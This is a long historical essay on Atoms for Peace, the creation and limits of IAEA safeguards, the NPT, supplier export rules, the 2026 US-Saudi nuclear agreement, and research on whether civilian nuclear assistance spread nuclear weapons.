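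The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential 1956 account, shows how slowly the American and Soviet governments looked for a solution. The Soviet government raised the problem again in September 1954 and a third time in November, when it accepted an American proposal for a joint study. Experts from six countries met in Geneva in the last week of August 1955. By then the United States had signed agreements with more than a dozen countries. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American delegation, reported that the Soviet experts did not deny that inspection could work but showed no enthusiasm for it.

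Moscow had its own reasons for raising the problem. It wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons first, and CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* notes that the Soviet press was using similar arguments by late May 1954 to reject Eisenhower's uranium pool. In 1955 the Soviet Union began offering its own reactors without requiring inspection, but it made customers return their used fuel, including the plutonium in it.

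In 1956 John Hall, who ran the AEC's international division, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace, given the doubts about inspection. He concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and less careful suppliers would take over the market. Hall was right that other suppliers existed, which was a reason to keep exporting but did not make inspection any more likely to work.

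### Writing the IAEA's statute

American, British and Canadian officials wrote the first full draft of the IAEA's statute in early 1955. It provided for some inspection but did not list inspection among the agency's functions. Late that year the State Department, the Defense Department and the AEC agreed that the United States needed stronger inspection provisions before it could supply the agency with uranium. Their proposals went to a group of twelve countries, which the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil had just joined. The group met in Washington from February to April 1956.

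The twelve governments gave the IAEA considerable powers over any project it assisted:

- It could examine the design of a plant and reject one that it could not inspect properly.
- It could require operating records and regular reports.
- It had to approve the method of reprocessing, and could demand custody of plutonium that a country did not need for its reactors.
- Its inspectors could go anywhere relevant, at any time, and question anyone who handled the material.
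- Its board had to report violations to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

A country could join the IAEA without accepting any inspection. The agency could inspect only where it had given help or where governments asked it to.

Homi Bhabha, representing India, thought even this went too far. He opposed inspecting natural uranium because countries with their own mines would escape inspection while importers would not. He also objected to following the material through each later generation, from imported fuel to the plutonium made in it to whatever that plutonium produced. He argued that a country that once asked for help would never be free of inspectors. The plutonium custody rule, he said, would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the IAEA's board, dominate the countries they assisted.

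Bhabha's complaint about inequality was fair, because inspectors would not visit the American, Soviet or British bomb factories. Several developing countries compared the system to colonial rule. Nehru (1954) had already discussed the risks of unequal international control in *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, a speech to the Indian parliament. But Bhabha's proposals would also have protected CIRUS, the natural-uranium reactor that Canada was giving India in those same months.

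France supported Bhabha on natural uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had asked for inspectors in October 1955 but was much less keen a year later. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes Moscow as backing India and other developing countries against safeguards while competing with the United States for influence. India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and France and Switzerland found a compromise on plutonium. The Americans, British and Canadians defeated most of the other attempts to weaken the text.

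At the final conference, in the autumn of 1956, Thailand proposed that a country should be able to ask the IAEA to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates considered this naive because they thought no sensible government would ask to be inspected. In a late-night session, a committee did not bother to write a rule on who would pay for these inspections. According to Fischer, Thailand's clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

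### Exports without inspectors

The IAEA opened in 1957 with little to inspect. The Soviet Union had pledged it 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and Britain 20, compared with the 5,000 kilograms that Eisenhower offered. Many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so they could choose the customers. Most reactors therefore went abroad under agreements with the United States, and American officials were responsible for checking them.

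In their 1957 progress report, the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission told the National Security Council that no inspections had yet taken place under any of the agreements, and that they had not solved the practical problems of carrying them out. This was less negligent than it sounds because hardly any enriched uranium had left the United States.

The council's objective, set in 1955, was to prevent the diversion of material that the United States supplied. The two agencies now thought that plutonium made abroad with American equipment was as big a problem, or perhaps a bigger one. They also admitted that India appeared "determined to avoid safeguards" and that Moscow had answered evasively when asked whether it wanted common rules. Canada had just told prospective buyers of its uranium that it planned to require safeguards, less than a year after promising India a reactor without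 them.

Inspection techniques were not ready. American scientists had considered mixing strong radiation sources into nuclear material to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need forty full-time inspectors. The IAEA did not adopt its first inspection rules until 1961, and they covered only reactors under 100 megawatts. It extended them to larger reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing plants in 1966, two years after India began separating plutonium.

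### How safeguards work, and what they miss

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. The operator records everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count fuel elements, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each period they then work out the balance:

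Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a research reactor, since a fuel element is either there or missing. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is in solution, in powder and on the inside of pipes, and every measurement has some error. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the total to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA estimates is needed for a first bomb. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty, but not eliminate it, by checking more often and watching the process.

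Thieves can exploit the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium* (von Hippel, 2004) describes a worker at a Russian fuel factory in 1992 who repeatedly stole weapons-grade uranium in amounts smaller than the plant's measurement error. He had collected 1.5 kilograms by the time police caught him during an unrelated investigation.

Inspectors might also raise the alarm only after a bomb was finished. The IAEA estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but it usually aims to detect the loss of such material within about a month. The warning is more useful for fuel still inside a reactor or a cooling pond, because the country would first have to reprocess it.

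Auditing declared material also does not reveal an undeclared plant, and inspectors cannot see what a government intends. Partly because of this second limit, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 rejected a system of national plants and international inspectors. The NPT later adopted such a system for most of the world.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before the NPT, inspection rights depended on the terms of each export. Inspectors could visit Israel's small American reactor at Soreq but had no right to enter Dimona, which France had supplied. The treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, required countries that joined to open all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities to IAEA inspection, whether they had imported it or produced it themselves.

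In return, the treaty's members promised one another the fullest possible exchange of civilian nuclear equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and all other nuclear explosives, so they could not defend a test as peaceful, as India, which had not joined, later did.

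The NPT had two serious gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their reactors and plants were inspected only where a supplier had required it. A member could also legally build an enrichment or reprocessing plant under inspection, then leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep the plant and its staff's expertise. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

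### The suppliers' group and the 1978 law

India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed a problem among the exporters, who had been competing for reactor sales and could lose business to more lenient suppliers if they set strict terms. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common terms. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France even though France had not joined the NPT.

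The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. Its members agreed to sell listed nuclear items only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them and promised not to use them in any nuclear explosive, which closed the loophole India had used. They also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. That year, France withdrew from a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan.

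By then Abdul Qadeer Khan was buying components for centrifuges instead of a complete plant. Many of the pumps, valves and electrical parts he wanted had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the suppliers' list. The group did not agree on controls for these dual-use goods until 1992, after Iraq had also bought such goods. That year it also began to require inspection of all of a country's nuclear activities as a condition of new supply.

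Congress had imposed that condition first, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, on countries without nuclear weapons that wanted American reactors or fuel. New agreements also had to give the United States a veto over reprocessing and the right to demand its material and equipment back if the recipient tested a nuclear explosive. Fischer treats the law as the end of Atoms for Peace.

The law worked better on new customers than on existing ones. India refused to open its other facilities to inspection, and in 1982 the United States let France take over supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station. Inspections continued at Tarapur, but India still had uninspected plants. Euratom, the European atomic community, rejected the American veto over its reprocessing, so presidents waived the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

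### Highly enriched fuel and its return

The AEC had already relaxed the 20 percent enrichment limit on exported uranium because scientists wanted more neutrons and longer-lasting fuel. Von Hippel found that by the mid-1970s most of the research reactors that the United States and the Soviet Union had exported ran on highly enriched uranium, usually weapons-grade.

The United States exported 26 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for research reactors between 1957 and 1992. Some of it came back as used fuel, but in January 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 17.5 tonnes were still abroad, in 51 countries. That is 700 times the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure for a first bomb. The number of possible bombs was lower because reactors had used up part of the uranium-235, but used research fuel usually retains more than half of its original uranium-235. The used fuel also becomes easier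 to steal as its radioactivity fades over the decades.

India's test helped persuade the American government to act on highly enriched uranium, although India had used plutonium. In 1978 the Department of Energy began developing low-enriched fuel that would fit existing reactors. Because such fuel is mostly uranium-238, engineers had to fit more than five times as much uranium into a plate of the same size. Highly enriched fuel contained 0.5 to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. By about 1990 engineers had reached 4.8 grams with a compound of uranium and silicon, which was dense enough to convert most of the foreign reactors that the United States supplied.

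In 1992 Congress gave foreign operators a stronger reason to convert by allowing them to receive highly enriched fuel only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed and they promised to switch once it did. By the end of 2003 the programme had converted 31 reactors, 11 of them in the United States. Soviet engineers had also reduced the enrichment of most of the fuel they exported, but only to 36 percent, which is still highly enriched.

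Getting the old fuel back took longer. In 1996 the United States offered to take back used fuel that accounted for about 5.2 tonnes of its exports, spread over 33 countries. The offer did not cover the other 12.3 tonnes, most of which had originally gone to France and Germany. By October 2003 the United States had received fuel that had originally contained 1.1 tonnes, about a fifth of the amount covered. Russia had recovered about 95 kilograms of unused fuel from Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Libya by the middle of 2004. Both countries continued to recover fuel after that.

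### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and regularly let inspectors into its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Their routine visits had covered only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material.

Iraq also planned to misuse nuclear material that was under inspection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet research reactor fuel before the inspectors' next visit. The war stopped the work. If the fuel had been low-enriched, Iraq would have had to enrich it further to make a bomb.

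In 1992, samples that North Korea had let inspectors take did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA asked to carry out a special inspection of two undeclared sites, a power it rarely used, but North Korea refused.

In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's ordinary NPT safeguards agreement. It lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and requires the government to report its research and relevant imports. Inspectors can also investigate suspicions at undeclared sites and take dust or soil samples, which may contain traces of secret work. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), 144 countries and Euratom have brought such protocols into force.

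The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021. But inspectors have a much better chance of finding a hidden plant in countries that accept the protocol, and other governments at least know to look harder at those that refuse.

### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt India from the rule it had adopted in 1992. The United States had asked for the exemption so that American and other foreign companies could sell India reactors and uranium without inspection of all India's nuclear facilities. India divided its programme in two and promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards. It remained free to use the other eight, and its weapons plants, as it chose.

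Supporters argued that India was never going to give up its bombs, so inspecting some more of its reactors was better than inspecting no more. But India kept the reactors that made its weapons plutonium closed to inspectors, and importing fuel for the reactors it opened left more of its scarce domestic uranium available for bombs. India also got the trade that the NPT offered as a reward for joining, even though it had never joined. It later signed an Additional Protocol, which critics consider weak.

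The rule had lasted sixteen years. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members can change them for an important customer if they all agree. In 2011 they adopted another rule, to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a country with an Additional Protocol or, until it had one, an approved regional arrangement. The American government is now testing that rule.

### The Saudi agreement of 2026

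The Trump administration wants to sell more reactors. In a document for Congress cited in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, the administration aimed for 20 nuclear business deals around the world and blamed earlier "inaction and indecision" for helping its competitors. The deal with Saudi Arabia is the most contentious. The two governments declared their negotiations complete in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and their energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026.

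For years American negotiators had asked Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates had agreed in 2009 to give up both technologies, and members of Congress call such terms the "gold standard". The Trump administration dropped the demands. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense, and the agreement allows enrichment up to 20 percent. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one option, a plant that Americans would build and run without letting the Saudis see its technology. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. If the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would reportedly be free to pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

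In place of the protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the agreement's extra powers apply only at sites where the two countries work together.

| What inspectors can do | Ordinary NPT agreement | With the Additional Protocol | Saudi Arabia under the 2026 terms |
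|---|---|---|---|
| Check declared nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visit uranium mines | No | Yes | No |
| Visit other parts of a declared site at short notice | Very limited | Yes | Only at joint US–Saudi sites, normally with 24 hours' notice |
| Follow up evidence at an undeclared site | Only by special inspection, which North Korea refused | Yes | Only by special inspection |

The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) claims that the two agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". That is hard to accept, because the bilateral agreement does little about hidden programmes like the one in Iraq that led to the Additional Protocol. A Saudi government that wanted a secret plant would presumably not build it where Americans worked. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that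 Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

The administration has a case, because Saudi Arabia has also sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and American staff in an enrichment plant would learn more about it than American officials could from outside. John Hall made a similar argument for staying in the market in 1956. But a weaker agreement with one customer also affects others. The Emirates' agreement entitles them to terms as favourable as those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the region, so they could ask to reopen their promise not to enrich.

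Objections in Congress concerned commerce as well as safety. WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* quotes Representative Brad Sherman, who wanted the Emirates' terms and said that American profits did not justify the risk. President Trump also said that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and recognise Israel, although the agreement does not mention this condition. He sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August for the ninety-day review that the law requires. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published by the Washington institute AGSI on 3 December 2026, expected it to take effect later that month. The Democrats won both houses in November, and the next Congress could still obstruct the work.

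### What suppliers could change after delivery

Suppliers could tighten the terms for an old customer when it still needed something from them. The best evidence is the conversion of research reactors. Powerful reactors use up their fuel and need regular deliveries. By 1995, operators had begun or finished converting 20 of the 38 larger foreign reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium from the United States. Von Hippel also lists 13 foreign reactors with American highly enriched fuel and no plans to convert. All were small and had been loaded with enough fuel for their lifetimes, so their owners did not need another American shipment. Cost may have mattered too, since the United States did not pay for foreign conversions.

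A second supplier could undo this pressure, which is why the suppliers' group and the exceptions it made both mattered. In the early 2000s, for example, Russia was selling highly enriched fuel to the last few Western European reactors that used it, without the conditions Congress had imposed in 1992.

None of these rules could constrain CIRUS. India made its own fuel and heavy water, so by 1974 Canada and the United States no longer supplied anything the reactor needed. They could only punish India by cutting off help to its power stations, and India accepted that loss. A right to demand the equipment back, like the one Congress required in 1978, would have strengthened their legal position, but they would still have needed India's consent to remove the reactor.

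Published information was harder still to control. France had released the details of reprocessing at Geneva in 1955, partly to press the United States to do the same, and no later export rule could make them secret again. Governments could still restrict the special equipment and materials needed to build a plant, and the suppliers' group concentrated on these. These restrictions could delay a country and make its purchases easier to notice, but only until it could make the equipment itself.

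## Did sharing speed the spread of the bomb

Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped write the 1978 law on American nuclear exports, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2003 that Atoms for Peace had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that "the jury has been in for some time" on the question. Political scientists have since tried to measure the effect of civilian nuclear help, but their results conflict, partly because they counted different kinds of help and looked at different outcomes.

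### What to compare

Foreign help could lead a country to start a weapons programme it would never otherwise have started, rescue one that would have failed, or speed up one that would have succeeded anyway. India is probably an example of the last, since Canada gave it a large reactor years before India could have built one alone. Help could also leave a country able to build a bomb quickly, whether or not it ever does.

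The statistical studies compare countries that received a lot of help with countries that received little or none. Weiss asked how the world would have looked if the United States had kept its 1946 restrictions, and comparing countries can't fully answer that. Engineers everywhere, including those in countries that never signed an agreement, could read the papers on reprocessing that scientists presented at Geneva in 1955. If those papers helped everyone, the help would not show up as a difference between countries, and neither would any benefit that all countries got from the NPT.

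Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, so classifying two or three of them differently can change a study's result.

### Agreements, fuel plants and reactors

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest case against civilian help, drawing on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Equipment and trained staff make a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that later feels threatened has more reason to start one. Fuhrmann found the effect even for training and research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If he is right, American officials in the 1950s were wrong to treat small research reactors as nearly harmless.

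But a signed agreement does not show that a country received any nuclear technology. By early 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 agreements, but only twelve countries had ordered a reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power station. A count of agreements therefore reflects governments' interest in nuclear technology as well as what they received, and governments that want a bomb are likely to be interested.

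Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied technical aid from the IAEA, the most widely available kind of nuclear assistance. They found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. This finding is awkward for an agency that also inspects for signs of weapons work. But the aid may not have caused the pursuit of weapons, because governments choose which projects to request, and one already considering a bomb would have had good reason to request help with fuel.

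Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at what he called sensitive assistance, in which one state helps another design a weapon, supplies it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He found twelve recipients. His analysis used records for 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for wealth, industry, alliances, rivalries and several other factors. He estimated that sensitive assistance raised a country's chance of getting its first bomb in a given year by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 percent.

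These estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's published margin of error implies that the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Only three of the nine countries that got the bomb had received sensitive help: China from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from France and China. The result remained statistically significant when he removed any one of the three, but not when he removed any two. Still, it is easy to believe that sensitive help raised a country's chances of getting the bomb. France gave Israel a reprocessing plant and a weapon design as well as a reactor, and Israel had a bomb within a decade.

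Kroenig's list of suppliers of sensitive help does not include the United States. He separately tested countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor, the main business of Atoms for Peace. These countries were, if anything, less likely to get a bomb. The association was negative in every version of the analysis and statistically significant in some. Kroenig suggests that countries may have been giving up weapons in return for civilian help, as the NPT intended.

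India fits badly into this scheme. Kroenig codes it as having got the bomb without sensitive help, because his definition excludes reactors, even those that make enough plutonium for a bomb every year. His reactor test puts India's CIRUS in the same category as a one-megawatt swimming-pool reactor that makes almost no plutonium. The average effect of such different reactors could be close to zero, or even negative, even if a few of them were dangerous.

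Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, debated Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that another political scientist, Philipp Bleek, ran models that supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of them, countries that received more civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and supposed that an omitted factor was responsible. He may have been right, but an omitted factor could just as well explain a finding that help made countries more likely to acquire the bomb.

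### Countries that already wanted a bomb

The most obvious missing factor is whether a government wants a bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 countries out of 100 want one, and that half of those 10 will build it with or without foreign help. Civilian agreements appeal to such countries, so 8 of the 10 sign one, compared with 32 of the other 90. Four of the 40 signatories (10 percent) then build a bomb, compared with one of the 60 other countries (less than 2 percent). The signatories look six times as likely to build a bomb, although the agreements made no difference.

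Sweden shows that a government may start a civilian programme with weapons already in mind. It set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a weapons programme, with plutonium as a useful by-product. Judging by the dates alone, someone might conclude that civilian work had given the Swedes the idea. Fuhrmann's finding that civilian help is most dangerous in threatened countries is hard to interpret for the same reason. A threat could lead a government to misuse the help, or it could be why the government wanted the help.

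To reduce this problem, Kroenig matched recipients of sensitive help with countries that had similar incomes, alliances, rivalries and political systems but had received none. The estimated effect grew to about thirteen times. But he could not match countries on what their leaders had privately decided, because the data did not record it.

Kroenig's comparison among countries that already had weapons programmes is more convincing, because all of them presumably had some interest in a bomb. But suppliers did not choose at random which countries to help. In other work he found that states tend to give sensitive nuclear help to countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a powerful enemy may also try harder to build a bomb.

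Civilian help can also look safer than it is if suppliers refuse the customers they distrust, because the remaining customers are less likely to seek weapons. Such refusals were probably less common with power reactors than one might expect. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found attempts to block reactor sales to Libya and Iran, both of which had already started weapons programmes, and only the attempt in Libya succeeded.

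### Power stations and political pressure

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice and sanctions more painful. The first two rows of the table below compare countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, and the others cover somewhat different periods. Except in the first row, a country with a power reactor under construction counts as having a programme.

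| Miller's measure | Without a power programme | With a power programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting only working power reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
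| Years of weapons work in which the country faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The 0.51 percent in the second row is weak evidence against nuclear power because it represents only about four weapons programmes in 780 years of national records. Countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller adjusted for this, a country with a power programme had 40 percent higher odds of starting weapons work, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold.

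The order of events also counts against a simple link between nuclear power and the bomb. Only five countries began a power programme before pursuing a bomb, and of these only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing one. Some scholars doubt that Argentina ever wanted a bomb. By Miller's definition, 28 countries with power programmes never pursued a bomb.

A nuclear power programme involves foreign contracts, visible buildings and usually inspectors, so intelligence agencies know where to look. They could miss weapons work in a country without one, such as Iraq. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium instead. Even with the extra attention that power programmes drew, American analysts overestimated the weapons work of countries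 that had them about half the time.

Miller left out research reactors because he wanted to know what power stations do. His results are therefore useful for judging a sale of power stations today, but much less useful for judging the exports of the 1950s. His data include India because of its power stations but exclude CIRUS, the research reactor that made the plutonium for India's nuclear test. Research reactors also bring less of the restraint he describes, because losing a small reactor is an inconvenience, whereas losing the fuel for a tenth or half of a country's electricity could be a disaster.

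Hymans offers a different reason why help might slow a weapons programme. He argues that scientists have to want to do the work, while other researchers often assume that a country gains whatever its supplier provides. Yugoslavia received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Its scientists made contacts abroad and could leave or complain, which Hymans thinks hastened the collapse of the country's nuclear programme. His account is plausible for Yugoslavia, though the programme had other troubles too. In India, enough of the scientists who trained abroad came home and stayed to keep the programme going.

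### Critics and defenders

Critics attacked Atoms for Peace well before India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1966 the defence writer Leonard Beaton called it "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history". The American strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter argued in the same decade that civilian and military nuclear technology were barely distinct. These were minority views until 1974, and they gained more followers after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

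Later critics have differed on how much the programme helped the bomb spread. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist, said of the Indian bomb that "we basically gave it to them". That overstates the American role. The United States sold India the heavy water and trained some of its scientists, but Canada gave the reactor and Indians designed the explosive. Henry Sokolski, another critic of nuclear exports, wrote in 2001 that the bomb would have spread without Eisenhower's programme, but less widely and much later.

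Sokolski's claim that the bomb would have spread later without Atoms for Peace is easier to defend than his claim that fewer countries would have got it. To show that fewer would have, he would need to name a country that would have failed or never tried without the program. India is the best candidate, but it might only have taken longer. South Africa is the next best, because its officials credited American training, but the country also had uranium, money and its own method of enrichment.

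Defenders say the programme bought inspection and influence. A National Security Council report made this argument in December 1957, predicting that American leadership in civilian nuclear energy would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". At the time it was mostly a hope, since inspectors had not yet visited anything under the agreements. Over the next twenty years, the United States did gain such influence over some customers:

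- Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear work. Most of them said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.
- South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless it gave up a reprocessing plant.
- Sweden had American heavy water in its reactors and could not use them for weapons without breaking the spirit of its agreement. By 1963 its officials also preferred light-water reactors, which needed American enriched fuel and came with inspection.

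Miller acknowledges that these are easy cases, because all three countries were friendly to the United States and two of them depended on it for protection. Taiwan and South Korea had also started their weapons programmes before their power programmes. But supplying their fuel gave the United States a threat short of abandoning them militarily. This threat worked less well on India, partly because American presidents had other priorities and waived the penalties.

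More recently, New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* defends sharing on the grounds that a customer will accept stricter terms from the United States than from a rival supplier. That may be true today, but the United States sold the heavy water for CIRUS without any inspection.

The largest benefit that defenders of Atoms for Peace claim is the NPT. Its non-nuclear members gave up the bomb in return for a promise of civilian technology, which would have meant little if suppliers had refused to share any. But Eisenhower's officials did not plan this exchange. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich found that the IAEA's founders "had neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" a worldwide role for the agency in stopping the spread of weapons (quoted in a review by the Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024).

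It is also hard to know how much the promise of technology helped to limit the number of nuclear states. A review of recent scholarship for H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), an online forum on international history, rejects the familiar story that the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone kept that number below ten. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries getting the bomb, for less than noble reasons. Many governments that signed had an ally's protection or no use for a bomb. By 1968, the United States had already given away much of what it could have offered in return for signing. It might have had more to bargain with if it and other suppliers had waited.

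### If the United States had kept refusing

Secrecy had a poor record of preventing the spread of the bomb even before 1953. According to Asterisk, an American intelligence report of 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Britain tested its own in 1952. Atoms for Peace began in 1953, so it cannot have contributed to either bomb.

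France would also have been hard to stop. It chose reactors that used natural uranium and graphite so it could make plutonium without depending on foreign suppliers, and it tested a bomb in 1960. China got parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants from the Soviet Union. Israel relied on France, and Pakistan relied on stolen Dutch designs and later on Chinese help. If the United States had refused to export research reactors, it would have made little difference to any of these countries' supplies of bomb material, though Pakistan would have missed some training.

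If the United States had refused to sell heavy water, India's CIRUS reactor might have started a few years late, once India could make its own. If the United States had refused to train Indian engineers, training them elsewhere would have taken longer. It could have delayed India much more by persuading Canada not to give India the reactor, but it was poorly placed to object in 1955, when it was itself offering reactors to dozens of countries.

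Rival suppliers emerged partly in response to American policy. The Soviet Union offered reactors to its allies partly to save face, and would have had less reason to if the United States had kept refusing to share its technology. Canada and France had their own industries and their own reasons to export, so they would probably have sold something anyway. No one has shown that Canada would have refused to supply India if the United States had refused to supply Turkey.

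A joint refusal by all the suppliers would have been more effective, and some evidence suggests that refusal can work. From the 1960s, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, and both turned it down. Kroenig attributes Egypt's failure to get a bomb to these refusals. But his own data record French help with reprocessing in 1980, which weakens the example, and Egypt may also have lost interest for other reasons.

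Denial would also have become less useful with time. The researcher Scott Kemp has argued that a country with fairly modest skills can build gas centrifuges by itself and run them with little risk of discovery. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In the 1950s, however, enrichment required enormous plants, and a large reactor was beyond the ability of most countries to build, so a supplier could hope to delay them for years by withholding technology.

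Technical ability spread much faster than the bomb did. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. All eight had or could have acquired much of the necessary technology, and the ones that stopped did so largely for political reasons. Sharing technology made their choices matter more, because countries that were able to build a bomb had to be persuaded not to.

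Many of these countries could still decide to build weapons. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had nuclear power programmes. He rightly regards this as much better than having 21 more nuclear-armed states. But a study that counts only finished bombs would classify Iran as a success, even though Iran has shown how dangerous it can be for a country to come close to a bomb.

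### The terms on which countries shared

The United States and Canada are easier to fault for how they shared nuclear technology than for sharing it at all. Small reactors with low-enriched fuel and radioactive isotopes for hospitals carried little risk. Most of the harm came from a few exports that were much more useful for weapons, and suppliers could have refused these or attached better terms while still sharing the rest. Even Hymans, who thinks critics make Atoms for Peace a scapegoat, calls the export of large quantities of weapons-grade fuel the most obvious of its excesses.

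Subsidies could increase or reduce the danger of proliferation, depending on what the recipient would otherwise have built. Canada's gift of a reactor let India skip a stage that might have taken a decade. But in the early 1960s the United States kept enriched uranium cheap to draw countries towards light-water reactors, and this helped steer Sweden's government away from a design better suited to making plutonium.

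Exporting without inspection is much harder to defend. American officials showed they knew the risk when they insisted on stricter safeguards for the natural-uranium reactor Israel requested in 1956. Israel went to France instead, so insisting on inspection did not always prevent a sale, but it did keep the United States from supplying the reactor that made Israel's plutonium.

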